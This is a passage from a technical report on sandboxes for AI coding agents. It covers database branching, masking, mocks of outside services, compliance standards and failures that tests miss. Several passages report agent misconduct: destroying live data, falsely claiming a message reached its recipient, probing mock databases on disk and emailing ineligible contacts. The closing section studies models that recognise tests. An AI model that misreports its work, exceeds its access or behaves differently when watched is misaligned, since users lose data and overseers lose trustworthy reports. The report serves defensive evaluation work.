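Restoring a database also requires knowing what was damaged, and the agents often didn't report this. Of the 739 trials in which the main models caused damage, at least 149 (20%) ended without a usable account of the damage. In 123 of these, the agent never filed a report, nearly always because it ran out of turns. Kaya and colleagues therefore advise operators to compare the database before and after the agent's work.

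## Test data and copies of the database

A restricted login limits what an agent can do to the rows in a database. The choice of rows determines which faults a test can reveal and how much private data the agent can read.

### Five kinds of test data

The web shop's owner could give the agent one of five kinds of database. An empty schema has production's tables and columns but no rows. Fixtures are a few handwritten rows. Synthetic records are rows that a program generates, in any quantity. A masked copy is production's data with names, addresses and other sensitive values replaced. A copy-on-write branch is a full copy that takes only seconds to make because it shares storage with the original.

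| Test data | Faults it can reveal | Private data it exposes | How it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty schema | Invalid statements, missing tables | None | Production's structure changes |
| Fixtures | Cases that somebody thought of | None, unless somebody pasted in a real record | Customers create new kinds of record and nobody adds them |
| Synthetic records | The same, plus slow queries and long locks | Little, though a generator trained on real records may reproduce some | The generator's rules fall behind production |
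| Masked copy | Most faults in real data, except those that masking hides | Whatever the masking missed | From the moment of copying, and each refresh needs masking again |
| Branch | Nearly all faults that come from the data itself | Everything in the database | From the moment of branching, but a new one takes seconds |

Fixtures include duplicate emails like the shop's only if the person or agent writing them thought of guests who later register. An agent's own fixtures are a poor check on its migration, because if it forgot about guest checkouts when writing the migration, it will probably forget them in the test rows too.

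The owner can improve synthetic records without showing the agent a single customer. Someone with access to production runs this query:

`SELECT count(*) FROM (SELECT email FROM customers GROUP BY email HAVING count(*) > 1) AS d`

If a count of the real data shows, say, 31,000 addresses with more than one account, the generator can produce the same number of duplicates. But people can only count faults they already suspect, and a copy of the real data can also reveal others.

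Masking can hide the fault that the test was meant to find. Suppose a migration makes an email column unique, but some accounts share an address. If the mask gives every account a new random address, the duplicates disappear and the migration passes. The mask therefore needs to give equal addresses equal replacements, but this may not be enough if it compares exact spellings. MySQL's default settings treat `Ana@example.com` and `ana@example.com` as equal, so a unique column rejects the second one. A mask that computes each replacement from the exact spelling replaces them with two different strings, and the migration passes despite the duplicate.

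Atomic Object's *Preview Environments with Neon's Database Branching* describes the older options for testing a proposed change: an empty database, a small set of rows maintained by hand, or a recent backup, which is slow to load if the database is large. With database branching, developers can test against a copy of the data without waiting for a backup to load.

### How a branch shares storage with its parent

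Xata, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, explains its branches roughly as follows:

1. The storage system keeps the database in blocks, say numbers 1 to 8, and an index records where each block is.
2. When someone creates a branch, the system makes a second index that points to the same eight blocks. It copies no data at this point, so the size of the database hardly matters.
3. A separate PostgreSQL server starts on the second index and reads the shared blocks.
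4. When the agent changes a row in block 3, the system copies that block first. The branch's index now points to its own version, and the parent's index points to a version without the change.
5. The same happens when production writes to a shared block, so new orders don't appear in the branch.

The agent could empty every table in the branch without removing any rows from production, because the branch never writes to a block that production's index uses.

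Neon, another PostgreSQL host, gets the same result differently. According to *Deep dive into Neon storage engine* (Linnakangas, 2023), Neon never overwrites data. It stores 8 KB pages and a numbered log of every change. To read a page, the storage system finds the newest stored version at or before a given log number and applies any later changes up to that number. A new branch starts empty and gets its own log. If the agent reads a page that the branch hasn't changed, the system fetches it from the parent. Because the old versions remain, a user can also branch from a past moment, within a limit the user sets.

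A branch needs extra space only for what changes. fn2's *Forking Postgres in 300ms* describes a home-made system that forks a prepared snapshot with ZFS, a file system that supports copy-on-write. Nine running copies took up 454 MB of disk in total. The space saved depends on how much data the agent changes. In a 10 GB database, which has about 1.3 million pages of 8 KB, an agent that changes a thousand scattered rows modifies about a thousand pages, or 8 MB, plus some index pages. If it updates every customer, it changes the whole customer table, and the system then has to store most of that table twice.

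A branch protects the parent's storage, but an agent may have other ways to reach the parent. A key that creates and deletes branches may also be able to delete the parent, much as PocketOS's token for web domains could delete a volume. So the agent should get only the branch's connection details.

Resetting the branch also doesn't undo what the agent did outside the database. *StateFork* (2026), from the DAPLab group at Columbia University, points out that after a few steps an agent's work has spread from the database tables into the wider computing environment. DAPLab has released two open-source systems, StateFork and Waypoint, that branch and restore that whole environment.

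### Keeping a branch current

A branch copies the database as it was at one moment. To get newer data from the parent, Databricks users can reset the branch, while Xata users delete it and create a new one. Permissions can also become outdated. Databricks keeps them separate for each branch, so if the owner withdraws a permission on production, existing branches don't change.

Changes don't flow back to production either. Xata's branches can't merge, so a team tests a migration on the branch and then runs the same migration on production. If the agent merges the shop's duplicate accounts by hand on Monday's branch, production still has the duplicates. Even if the agent wrote a cleanup script, a guest may register on Tuesday in a way the script doesn't handle. Running everything again on a fresh branch shortly before release takes little effort and reduces this risk.

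Neon's *Promoting Postgres Changes Safely to Production* mentions another problem: stale previews pile up. If they branch from production, each one also holds a forgotten copy of customer records. Neon lets users set an expiry date for a branch, and its *Branching* guide suggests this for AI-driven development, among other uses.

### Replit after the SaaStr deletion

Replit used database branches for its snapshots. According to Neon, each checkpoint paired a saved version of the code with a branch of the database. To preview a checkpoint, Replit loaded the code and the agent's memory from that moment and connected them to the branch. To roll back, it replaced the current database with the branch. This is a good way to undo an agent's work, but as long as an app had only one database, a rollback would also have undone any changes its customers had made since the checkpoint.

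In July 2025, after its agent deleted SaaStr's live data, Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported the change while it was still in beta. Replit did not shut down shared legacy databases until 8 June 2026, and its guide *Development and production databases* still includes instructions for checking whether an app uses the same database for development and production.

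As of November 2026, `DATABASE_URL` points to the development database in the agent's sessions and to the production database in the published app. The agent can't change the production database, but for most apps it can read the data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. This protection is much stronger than SaaStr's code freeze because it doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction. However, it covers only databases that Replit manages. If a user connects both development and the published app to the same outside database, they share live data again.

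Changes to the database's structure reach production when the user publishes the app. Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that a tool called drizzle-kit compares the development and production databases and writes the statements that would make production match development. Replit tries these statements on a temporary branch of production. It flags changes that could remove data, offers a preview of the app on the migrated copy, and alters production only after the user approves.

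With this approach, the web shop's agent could have added the unique rule in a development database full of invented customers, and the trial on a branch would still have exposed the real duplicates. But the comparison shows only how the two structures differ, not how they came to differ. If the agent renames the column `phone` to `mobile`, the change looks like one column was removed and another added. Replit prompts the user to confirm the rename when publishing, and if the user doesn't, production loses the phone numbers.

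Publishing carries tables, columns, indexes and constraints over to production, but not functions, procedures, grants or triggers. A trigger is a rule that the database runs automatically when data changes. Suppose the agent writes one that lowers the stock count with every order. It works in development but never reaches production, so the live shop keeps selling items that have run out. Somebody could catch this by placing an order in the preview and checking the stock. The user can run the missing statements on production by hand, but Replit calls this an unsupported flow.

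The two databases also run on different infrastructure. Since 4 December 2025 Replit has hosted new development databases itself, on a system called Helium, while production databases have stayed on Neon. Replit's *Production Databases* warns that the two differ in environment variables, storage limits and connection behaviour. Helium runs PostgreSQL 16 and production runs 16 or 17, so an app developed on version 16 may run on 17 when it goes live.

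For example, the production database, Neon, requires encrypted connections, but the development database, Helium, doesn't use them, so code that requires encryption fails in development. Replit advises users to turn encryption on only in production. The app then works in both places, but development never uses the production setting, so a mistake in that setting won't show up until the preview or the release.

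Replit accepted these differences, but the change also brought gains. The development database can now be reached only from inside the app, whereas anyone with a leaked Neon connection string could have read and changed the old one. A checkpoint rollback restores the code, the development database and the agent's memory without changing production. For production, Replit's *Data recovery* offers restores to any moment in the past 7 or 28 days, depending on the plan.

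### How private data and live connections get out of a copy

Read-only access stops an agent from changing production data, but not from copying private data out of it. Replit's suggested prompt for finding out which database an app uses asks the agent, among other things, to show the five newest rows of the main production table. In the web shop, those rows could hold the details of five real customers, which would then go to the model's host with the rest of the prompt and may also end up in the harness's logs. Deleting a branch later doesn't remove these copies. An agent can often answer the same question from a row count or a list of column names, which contain no customer data.

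A copy also carries working connections to the outside world. Many applications store webhooks, which are web addresses the software calls when something happens. If the shop keeps its courier's webhook in a settings table, every branch has that address too. An agent that marks a test order as shipped could then send a real courier to collect a parcel, even though the change to the order never reaches production. Stored keys and queued emails cause the same kind of problem.

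Masking usually works column by column, but sensitive data often sits outside the obvious columns. A rule for the `email` column won't change a phone number in a support note or a supplier's password in a block of settings. A search of the copy for passwords should cover free text and settings too. The team should also replace keys with invalid ones and redirect stored addresses, for example to domain names ending in `.invalid`, which internet standards reserve for names that must never work.

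Production data has to be masked before the agent gets access. Xata advises users to create development branches from an anonymised staging replica instead of from production. The order matters even more on a system that keeps history, such as Neon. If the owner branches production there and masks the branch afterwards, the unmasked rows remain in storage, and anyone who can branch production could create another branch that contains them.

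### What the standards require

The strictest rules about test data apply to payment cards. The current version of the PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), known as PCI DSS, has four requirements that bear on test environments:

- 6.5.3: Organisations separate pre-production environments from production and enforce the separation with access controls. They may do this logically or physically.
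- 6.5.4: They separate roles and functions between the two, so that only reviewed and approved changes go live.
- 6.5.5: They keep live card numbers out of pre-production, unless that environment belongs to the protected cardholder data environment and meets all the same requirements.
- 6.5.6: They remove test data and test accounts before a system goes into production.

Replit lets users fill a new production database with development data, but warns that the data may include test accounts.

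The council doesn't accept testing of pre-production environments alone as a way to determine PCI DSS compliance, because an assessor can't perform many of the checks there (*Can PCI DSS compliance be determined by testing only pre-production environments*).

ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, has two relevant controls. High Table's guide to control 8.31 lists using separate domains for development, testing and production, documenting the rules for deployment, and keeping sensitive information out of test environments unless it is adequately protected. Control 8.33 requires organisations to select, protect and manage test information appropriately. ISMS.online's *Control 8.33 Test Information* adds that organisations should keep personal data out of development and testing altogether.

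UNC Charlotte's *Standard for Protection of Test Data* turns such guidance into rules. The university follows ISO/IEC 27002, the companion code of practice. It requires an audit trail, documented authorisation every time someone copies production information into a test environment, and, where practical, erasure of that information as soon as the test is over.

SA-3, an entry in NIST's catalogue for American federal systems, covers how organisations develop systems. Its first enhancement, as reproduced in *SA-3 System Development Life Cycle*, requires organisations to protect development, test and integration environments in proportion to the risk. The second requires a test environment with live data to have the same level of protection as the data. In the accompanying discussion, on myctrl.tools, NIST warns that using personal information in testing, research and training makes unauthorised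 disclosure more likely.

### Where the rules leave agents out

These rules apply to an agent's environment, but they barely cover the agent itself. Requirement 6.5.4 is about people, and the council's guidance is based on the idea that two people would have to collude to hide an improper change. If one agent writes a change and another copy of the same model approves it, an improper change can get through without collusion because both can make the same mistake. The requirement doesn't specify whether the second agent's approval counts as a review. Under a cautious reading, a person would still have to review the change.

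For small teams, the PCI Security Standards Council suggests that a developer can use an administrator's account in development and a separate account with ordinary user access in production. PCI DSS also extends some of its access rules to accounts used by software. An agent with its own account can fit well into this scheme, but if it runs under a developer's login, the access controls can't distinguish it from the developer.

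It is less clear how the rules apply to prompts and logs. The stated aim of 6.5.5 is that live card numbers cannot be present in pre-production outside the protected environment. It doesn't mention a model's context, but an agent that prints a live card number may send it to an outside company and leave it in a transcript. That seems to fall short of the aim unless the model provider and the logs have the same protection. Erasure rules raise a similar problem, because deleting the test database doesn't delete the transcript.

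High Table's list for control 8.31 also includes identification labels in menus and system displays, which help a person who is about to click in the wrong window. An agent that works through a shell may never encounter these labels, so its environment needs one in the text it reads. The agent also needs a login that doesn't work on production, in case it ignores the label.

Authorising every copy made sense when a copy took hours. Xata can now create a database branch for each proposed code change, and an agent might propose thirty in a day, too many for anyone to authorise carefully. A team could instead authorise one masked copy, check it thoroughly, and let the agent branch from it as often as it needs.

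## Stand-ins for email, payments and other outside services

When a customer places an order, the web shop's software updates its own database, charges a card through a payment provider, sends a confirmation email and books a courier. If an agent tests the checkout against the real services, somebody may be charged, emailed and sent a parcel, and resetting the database branch won't undo any of this.

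A sandbox therefore needs stand-ins for these services. The shop's code usually reads each service's address from a setting, which the owner can change to the address of a harmless program on the same machine. But an agent that finds the provider's real address in the documentation can still call it, so the sandbox also has to block that address, or at least contain no key that works there.

### What each kind of stand-in can show

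| Stand-in | What a test with it can show | Where it departs from the real service |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses | Whether the code sends a request and can read a normal reply | It has no memory, and it fails only in ways that somebody wrote in |
| Stateful mock, which keeps its own records | Whether a series of steps leaves the right records behind | Wherever its author misunderstood the service or left something out |
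| Recorded and replayed traffic | Whether the code copes with replies that the service really sent | It has no answer to a new request, and the recording ages |
| The vendor's own test mode | Whether the vendor's software accepts the request | No bank, courier or recipient is behind it |
| A language model that imitates the service | What an agent tries to do with a service that nobody has built a mock for | It invents replies and forgets changes |

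Fixed responses can mislead an agent when it checks its own work. *Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that stored one reply for each call. If an agent using that system reads a shopping cart, removes an item and reads the cart again, it still sees the item. The agent may reasonably conclude that the removal failed and try something else.

Memory also matters when models train on simulated services. Lee and colleagues trained seven small models twice, once with a simulator that had a record of the earlier calls and once with one that didn't. The models trained with the record scored higher in all 28 comparisons, by 3 to 27 percentage points.

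Replay tools record real exchanges with a service and return the stored reply when the same request comes again. This works well for a fixed test suite, which sends the same requests every time, but less well for an agent, which composes requests that nobody recorded. Someone also has to make each request to the real service first, and the recording may contain customer names and working keys.

Payment providers such as Stripe offer test modes. The shop uses a test key and made-up card numbers, some of which are designed to be declined, and no money moves. Because the vendor's own software processes the request, a wrong parameter name fails as it would in production. However, the sandbox is less contained because it needs a network connection to the vendor. At Stripe, test and live requests go to the same address, so a live key that got into the sandbox could result in real charges.

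### ClawsBench: mocks checked against real accounts

*ClawsBench* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tests office agents on mocks of Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Docs, Google Drive and Slack, so that no real accounts are at risk. Each mock runs as a separate program with its own small database. The test harness saves the database before a task and compares it with the database afterwards. The comparison shows which emails an agent sent or which files it shared, regardless of what the agent reports. Like any stateful mock, these can behave differently from the real service wherever their developers misunderstood it.

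Li and colleagues checked the mocks against 169 pairs of requests and responses that they had captured from real accounts. They compared the mocks' responses with the real ones at every level of nesting, including which fields were present, what type each value had, and what else changed after a write. They turned the comparisons into 328 automated tests and kept a list of which parts of each interface the mocks and tests covered.

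This process found 11 recurring classes of bug in the mocks, all of which the team fixed, and 65 quirks of the real interfaces. Some of the bugs look trivial but would matter to a program:

- After a change, the mock returned the whole record, while the real service returned only a few fields. Code that reads one of the other fields from that reply works in the test and crashes in production.
- The mock returned an empty field as `null`, while the real service left the field out. Code that asks whether the field exists gets opposite answers.
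- The mock lacked items that every real account has from the start.
- A write changed other records in a different way from the real service.

The 11 classes of bug found in mocks that were meant to be faithful are good evidence that reading the documentation isn't enough to build a faithful mock. *MCP-Persona* (2026) provides more evidence by comparing simulated tools for Lark, a workplace app, with 50 real interactions, half of which had failed. Simulated tools built from documentation alone returned generic error messages where the real server returned specific codes.

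Agents act on the error codes a mock returns. In ClawsBench, two models received Slack's `channel_not_found` error, posted the message to Slackbot (Slack's built-in bot) instead, and reported that the intended person had received it. A mock that returned a vaguer error might not have revealed this behavior.

ClawsBench's mocks implement 189 of the five interfaces' 248 methods, including only 45 of Slack's 83. Gmail has 33 captured pairs for 62 implemented methods, so at least 29 of those methods have no real response for comparison. The mocks also omit rate limits, delays and simultaneous users.

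A mock can also differ from a real service in ways that change the agent's behavior. These mocks displayed the warning "Authentication is disabled", which no real service would print. In a harness called OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 refused to continue after this warning in 39 runs, but in OpenAI's Codex harness it continued despite the warning. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate of unsafe actions of the six models in OpenClaw, 7%, and Li and colleagues attribute part of that to its refusals, so the warning made the model look safer.

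Agents in these tests also looked for the mocks' databases on disk, which they could not have done with Google's. They did not have permission to read the files, and no agent gained access in any of the 7,224 runs. On a developer's laptop, the agent often runs under the same user account as the mock, so it could open the database and edit it.

### ClawEnvKit's case for mocks

*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) argues that mocks are sufficient stand-ins for real services. ClawEnvKit automatically generates test tasks and any mock services they need. Its main argument is that the interface determines which skills an agent needs, such as choosing a tool, filling in its parameters and recovering from errors. By this reasoning, if a mock has the same addresses, parameters and response structures as the real service, an agent that succeeds with the mock has shown that it can succeed with the real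 service.

ClawEnvKit's mock services don't have the same interfaces as the real ones. The paper's example of an identical interface is a request to `/gmail/send`, but the real Gmail API address is longer and includes a version and a user, and the real service requires the message in a special encoding. To generate a new service, ClawEnvKit prompts a language model for a "simplified" server with four to seven addresses.

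ClawEnvKit examined 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten calls and still scored badly, and found no case where the grader had rejected a valid solution. In 43 of the 52, the agent had used a wrong parameter name. Those names were wrong for the mock, but the real service might have accepted some of them. The check also looks only for scores that are too low. Scores that are too high are a bigger concern for a team that wants to release an agent's code, because the code could pass on the mock and fail on the real service.

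The other argument, that scores on 1,040 tasks and on a smaller set of 104 differ by less than 2%, doesn't hold for every model. One scored 43.6 on the large set and 51.4 on the small one. Both sets use the same mocks, so even perfect agreement would be little evidence that the mocks behave like the real services.

In its limitations section, however, the paper describes mock services as the most significant gap between ClawEnvKit and real deployment. It lists rate limits, logins, changing interfaces and dependence on outside events among the things the mocks don't reproduce. Some of these would matter a great deal to the web shop.

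**Rate limits.** ClawEnvKit disrupts a random 25% of calls to imitate unreliable services. About a third of these calls return "too many requests", another third return a server error, and the rest succeed after a delay of two to four seconds. Because the disruptions are random, an agent that retries immediately avoids an error more than four times in five. Under a real rate limit, immediate retries keep failing because the service counts each request. Every model in the study scored 100 out of 100 for recovering from errors, which suggests that the test was too easy to distinguish them.

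Suppose the shop's agent writes a script that emails 31,000 customers about their duplicate accounts. The mock accepts every message, but the real provider stops accepting them after 10,000. If the script didn't record whom it had emailed, running it again emails the same 10,000 people a second time.

**Delayed effects.** Some payments stay pending for days, emails bounce after the provider has accepted them, and customers dispute charges weeks later. ClawEnvKit can only delay the reply. If the mock marks every payment as complete immediately, an agent's code can send out goods before the money arrives and still pass the test.

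**Permissions.** ClawsBench's mocks imitate some permissions, such as who can open a file in Drive, but they don't check logins. A mock that does check logins may still be wrong if its author misunderstood what the real service allows. For example, if someone at PocketOS had written a mock of Railway's interface believing that the company's token could only manage domains, the mock would have rejected the deletion that the real service accepted.

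Vendors add, rename and retire fields in their schemas, so mocks can become outdated. Li, Choe and colleagues captured or refreshed their pairs between 19 and 27 March 2026, within two weeks of their tests, so their mocks were current at the time. A single command runs their capture and comparison. Running it regularly against a real account with nothing valuable in it would reveal schema changes.

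ClawEnvKit's argument is reasonable for comparing agents, since an agent that can't fill in a simple mock's parameters will probably struggle with Gmail too. It is a much weaker reason to expect code that works on a mock to work in production. Neither project ran the same tasks on its mocks and on real accounts, so their results don't show how often success on a mock carries over to the real service. *ClawsBench* acknowledges that simpler mocks might have produced the same scores.

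### Four silent faults in one sandbox

*Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, September 2026) describes a mock that returned wrong answers without any error, which is harder to notice than a crash. The study simulates a small Hong Kong asset manager with 415 made-up contacts. An agent has to email quarterly updates to clients who are eligible and have agreed to receive marketing, while a simulated manager keeps asking for more recipients. The emails were well contained because the sending tool only wrote to a log and every address ended in `.invalid`.

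The tools that returned data were the problem. During pilot runs, Voroshilov found four faults:

1. If the agent wrote a search in a form that the tool didn't recognise, the tool returned an empty list. The agent had asked a reasonable question and learned, wrongly, that nobody matched.
2. If the agent misspelled a field name, the tool ignored that filter. The agent then received the whole database and believed that it had filtered it. It could have emailed people it meant to exclude, and the log would have made this look deliberate.
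3. Every client's portfolio returned the same plausible figures. An agent that looked up the wrong client had no way to notice.
4. The tool returned records in the order in which a script had generated them, so a broader search produced the fifty contacts who best met the rules. The agent couldn't reach the people it wasn't supposed to email, however hard it tried.

The fourth fault is the most worrying because it made the agent look safe by completely hiding the behaviour the study was meant to measure, which was whether agents contact people they shouldn't. Voroshilov found it by looking for ways the sandbox might be protecting the agent, not through a failing test. In the final experiments, when the agent's instructions didn't say who was eligible, it contacted ineligible people in 13 of 15 runs and emailed up to 220 people, although only 14 contacts were eligible.

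Voroshilov invalidated six pilot runs and discarded another 45. A script now makes 15 checks before any run. Checks for faults like these are easy to write once somebody has thought of them. For example, a search with a misspelled field should return an error, two clients should have different figures, and a search without the consent filter should return somebody who hasn't consented.

How a mock should handle unrecognised parameters depends on the service, though. Some real interfaces ignore them, so a faithful mock of one of those should too. A developer who corrects this behaviour only in the mock hides a fault that still exists in production.

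### Services imitated by a language model

Building a good mock takes a lot of work, so some researchers have a language model simulate the service instead. Ruan and colleagues introduced this approach to agent safety testing in 2023 with ToolEmu. According to ClawsBench, ToolEmu covered 311 tools and 144 tasks.

The imitating model gets a description of the tool and the agent's call, and writes the reply the service might have sent. In *SynthTools* (2025), it also gets a record of the current state and must return suitable errors for bad calls. Lee and colleagues give it the earlier calls to the same app, a made-up user and the date. Ordinary code checks the format of each reply, and a model then checks whether it makes sense.

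Estimates of how often these imitations go wrong depend heavily on how researchers measure it. Lee and colleagues had another model judge 26,716 simulated replies from 1,000 successful runs, and it rated 96.0% as valid. At about 27 calls per run, that leaves roughly one bad reply per run. For 469 calls that read something the agent had changed earlier, the valid share fell to 88.7%. These figures probably overstate reliability because the runs had already passed a quality filter. The apps were also invented, so the judge could only check whether replies were consistent, not whether they matched a real service.

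Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test in *EnvSimBench*. They took 400 calls from 167 simulated environments whose tools exist as working code, and ran the code to get the correct results. Seven models then had to predict each reply and every change to the stored data. Their task was easier than that of most imitators, because they saw both the data before the call and the tool's code.

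The models correctly left the data alone at least 99% of the time when the call changed nothing, but when it changed something, they got the resulting data exactly right in only 10–23% of cases. Letting them reason first raised this to 19–25%. In a larger follow-up, accuracy was 53–81% for a single change and 1–6% for five changes.

Requiring an exact match is harsh, because one wrong timestamp counts as a failure and a model that hasn't read the clock can't reliably produce the right one. The benchmark also contains many calls that change several things at once, and newer models may do better. But some of the errors were serious. Four models rejected three valid wildlife sightings. One of the models invented duplicates, and the other three marked ordinary latitudes as invalid. In another case, a model reported that a task was already complete, although the data in the prompt listed it as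 in progress.

Four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50% to 64% of the time when they got the data wrong on calls that should have changed at least three things. This helps explain the gap between the two studies. A judge that reads replies will approve "refund complete" even if the imitation hasn't reduced the shop's balance, and the error appears only if somebody asks for the balance later. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), evaluators compare each simulated reply with the real tool's output, including empty results and errors, which is a better test than plausibility.

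An imitated service can still show what an agent is inclined to do. If the shop's agent asks an imitated payment provider to refund every order from last year, that request is evidence almost regardless of the reply. The agent's later steps are weaker evidence, because it may be reacting to something the model imitating the service made up. An invented refusal is especially misleading, since it can make a destructive request look harmless when the real service would have carried it out.

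For repeated tests, it is usually better to have the language model write the mock as ordinary code, as ClawEnvKit does. The code may contain the same misunderstandings, but it repeats them on every run, so a developer can find them by comparing the mock with the real service and fix them once.

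## Failures that a test environment does not show

A change by the web shop's agent can pass every test on a fresh masked copy of the database, with accurate mocks, and still take the shop down on Friday evening. Software engineers have studied failures like this for decades, mostly in code that people wrote, but an agent's query can overload a database in the same way.

### Six causes

Test environments rarely have production's load. Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, analysed thirty incidents, half from interviews with engineers and half from public reports. In one, a team changed its database setup and saw nothing wrong until the daily peak, when the database fell behind and other parts of the system failed too. A test can also end before enough data builds up to cause a failure. In another incident, new code logged more than before and filled the disk, but this took longer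 than the code had spent in testing.

Timing failures depend on the order in which operations happen. If two customers of an online shop buy the last lamp at the same moment, both requests may read a stock of one before either writes zero, and the shop sells the lamp twice. An agent that tests the checkout by placing one order at a time will never see this failure.

Configuration often differs between testing and production. One team in Sillito and Kutomi's sample used a local cache (a store of frequently needed data) in testing and a distributed one in production. With the distributed cache, the program had to convert stored data back into objects. The code for this had a defect, which the tests missed because they never ran that code. Teams also tend to check configuration changes less carefully than code. At one company, code changes took hours or days to go out, but configuration changes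 could go out worldwide in seconds, and one of these caused a global outage of several services.

Old or irregular records trigger faults that nobody thought to test for. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (Gazzola, Mariani and colleagues, 2017) describes a programming tool that couldn't retrieve folders whose names ended in a space. The specification didn't mention such names, so testers had no reason to try one. Generated data also tends to miss irregular cases. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (Liu and David, 2026) notes that simulated data is typically clean and often lacks the noise and rare events of real data.

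Outside providers can change a service after the tests have passed. In *What bugs cause production cloud incidents?* (2019), Liu, Lu and colleagues studied 112 severe incidents that software bugs caused in Microsoft's Azure cloud over six months of 2018. Changes to a service's interface accounted for about one in eight. For example, a service that used to return an empty list when a search found nothing may start to return a "not found" error, which breaks programs that rely on the old behavior. A mock would keep returning the empty list until somebody updated it.

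Finally, tests rarely include the habits of the people who operate production. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, an engineer had been running a script by hand to delete old versions of an application. He left the team, nobody else knew about the script, and the disk eventually filled up. In another, somebody accidentally deployed year-old configurations. An agent that takes over a colleague's work could also drop a task like the clean-up script, because it has access only to what somebody wrote down.

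### What three machines can reproduce

*Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) provides strong evidence that serious faults can be found outside production. The study used a random sample of 198 severe failures that users had reported in five systems for storing or processing data, including the databases Cassandra, HBase and Redis. These systems often run on large clusters of machines, but 98% of the failures could be reproduced on three machines or fewer, and 84% on one or two. Unit tests, which are small automated tests of one part of a program, could reproduce 77%. In 74% of cases, the failure happened every time the right events occurred in the right order.

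Developers used a short test to reproduce an HBase failure that looks as if it could happen only in production. A server lost its network connection, and the coordinating server treated it as dead and began to recover its data from its log. The first server then came back, opened a new log and accepted new data. The coordinator handed everything to another server without reading the new log, so the new data was lost. The test starts three processes and triggers these events in order.

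Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning that they affected all or most users. In 92% of these 48, the software had detected an error that need not have been serious and then handled it badly. Simple tests of the error-handling code would have exposed the fault in 58% of the catastrophic failures. Some of that code was empty or contained only a note that it still had to be written. The web shop's agent can test this kind of code in an ordinary sandbox by making a mock return errors.

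However, reproducing a known failure is much easier than finding an unknown one. Most of the failures (77%) needed at least two events, and the order of events mattered in 88% of those. Yuan and colleagues knew which events to trigger, whereas a tester before release would have had to guess. The sample may also favour reproducible failures, since it includes only reports that developers had confirmed and resolved.

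One exception was a failure that appeared only when more than 1,024 clients connected at once. Another 24 failures mostly depended on the timing of threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. Adding a single line of logging can make such a failure disappear. None of the 198 failures depended on the specific contents of users' data, but these systems mostly store data without interpreting it. The shop's migration, by contrast, fails because of what the rows contain.

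Gazzola and colleagues examined 119 bug reports from users of the office suite OpenOffice, the content manager Nuxeo and three add-ons for the programming tool Eclipse. They judged that 70% of the faults were extremely hard or impossible to find before release. But only two of the 119 required conditions that nobody could have created at the time, such as software that didn't exist yet. The most common difficulty was the large number of possible combinations. Of the 70 hard faults with known steps, 54 took three steps or fewer to trigger once the right file or setting was in place.

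The two studies are compatible. A modest test environment could have shown most of these failures if somebody had run the right tests. Many teams will therefore probably find more failures by testing a wider range of inputs than by building a larger copy of production. Agents can help because they write tests quickly.

### Severe incidents at Microsoft

Cloud services also fail for reasons that have little to do with the code under test. *How to Fight Production Incidents?* (2022) examines severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. In a talk on the study, Satarin (2023) breaks down the causes of 152 of them:

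| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Bug in the code | 27.0% |
| Failure of a service that Teams depends on | 16.4% |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% |
| Error during deployment | 13.2% |
| Bug in the configuration | 12.5% |
| Database or network | 10.5% |
| Authentication | 4.6% |

About 60% of the incidents had causes other than code or configuration bugs. A sandbox that runs only the new code would show few of these, even if it ran the code perfectly.

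The study is less clear about how much improved testing would have helped. The researchers named some form of testing as useful automation for about 32% of incidents, and automatic alerts or triage for 15%. But when they recorded the main lesson of each incident, they chose better monitoring (15.8%) more often than better testing (9.9%), and for more than a third the lesson was unclear. They had also excluded about 35% of incidents because those had no complete review.

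These percentages describe the failures that got past Microsoft's existing tests. Liu, Lu and colleagues found few mistakes in Azure's configuration files because, they explain, Microsoft's tools catch most such mistakes earlier. A small company without those tools would see a different mix of failures, probably with more simple errors.

Some parts of a codebase also seem to let more faults through than others. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 defects found after release with the same number that developers had caught earlier in the same open-source projects. The escaped defects were concentrated in older, frequently changed code, and the code's history distinguished the two groups better than its structure did. An automatic classifier sorted the defects by label, wording and reporter, and a manual check of 400 cases found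 12 mistakes.

Part of this pattern may arise because a defect that surfaces after release has had more time to age. Still, it makes sense to trust a passing test less when an agent edits an old file that many people have patched than when it edits a new one.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike ordinary software, a coding agent may form a belief about whether it is being tested, and may act differently as a result. Its behaviour in the sandbox would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in production, even if the sandbox matched production in every technical respect.

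Researchers measure this recognition in two main ways. One is to search the model's reasoning and replies for remarks about being tested, which misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down. The other is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it came from a test, which measures an ability the model may not use unless asked.

At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared traditional tests of GPT-5.2 with real ChatGPT conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026).

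| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Separate calls to the model, when asked, classified the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model reasoned about how somebody was overseeing it | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model reasoned that it was in an alignment test (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.8% | 0.018% |

The ranges cover different groups of tests, including two coding benchmarks, the public SWE-Bench and OpenAI's private MonorepoBench. The model recognised transcripts from both almost every time. The clues were often obvious, such as a request to produce a file called `solution.py`. The comparison is slightly unfair for coding, though, because the real conversations came from ChatGPT rather than a coding agent.

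In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell simulated coding sessions from real ones. They collected sessions in which AISI staff had used Claude Code, summarised the tasks, and had models repeat them in a simulated environment, where another model played the user and wrote the tools' output. Three Claude models then saw a real and a simulated session side by side and had to say which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

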